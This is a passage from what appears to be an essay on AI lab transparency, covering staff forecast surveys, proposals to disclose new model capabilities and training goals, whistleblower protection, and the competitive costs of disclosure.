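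The survey would have to be better than the one in Anthropic's February risk report. METR recommended asking more people, framing the questions differently and offering more finely divided answers. Anonymity would also help, since employees may not want their managers to know they doubt the company's plans. Anthropic's lawyers might still object to the survey, because investors could treat an average staff forecast as a promise.

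#### Radical transparency

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that labs tell the public about important new abilities in models still under development, publish the goals they train models to follow, explain why they think the models are safe, and protect employees who report problems. Promptly disclosing new abilities would remove much of the lead that insiders get from using unreleased models. Protecting whistleblowers would make it less risky for them to make statements against a lab's interest, so outsiders would hear more of those statements.

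The main drawback of disclosing a new ability is that rivals learn what is possible. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release, and earlier disclosure might have let them start sooner. A lab could reduce this drawback by describing what a model can do but not how the lab trained it. Buck says the most extreme versions of radical transparency would need political will that doesn't exist, though he thinks intermediate versions are plausible.

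Buck thinks AI-assisted research might give one lab a secure lead. That lab would then have little reason to accept new disclosure rules, just when a few months' warning would matter most to outsiders. Governments and evaluators will probably find it easier to get labs to agree to such rules while several are still close in capability.
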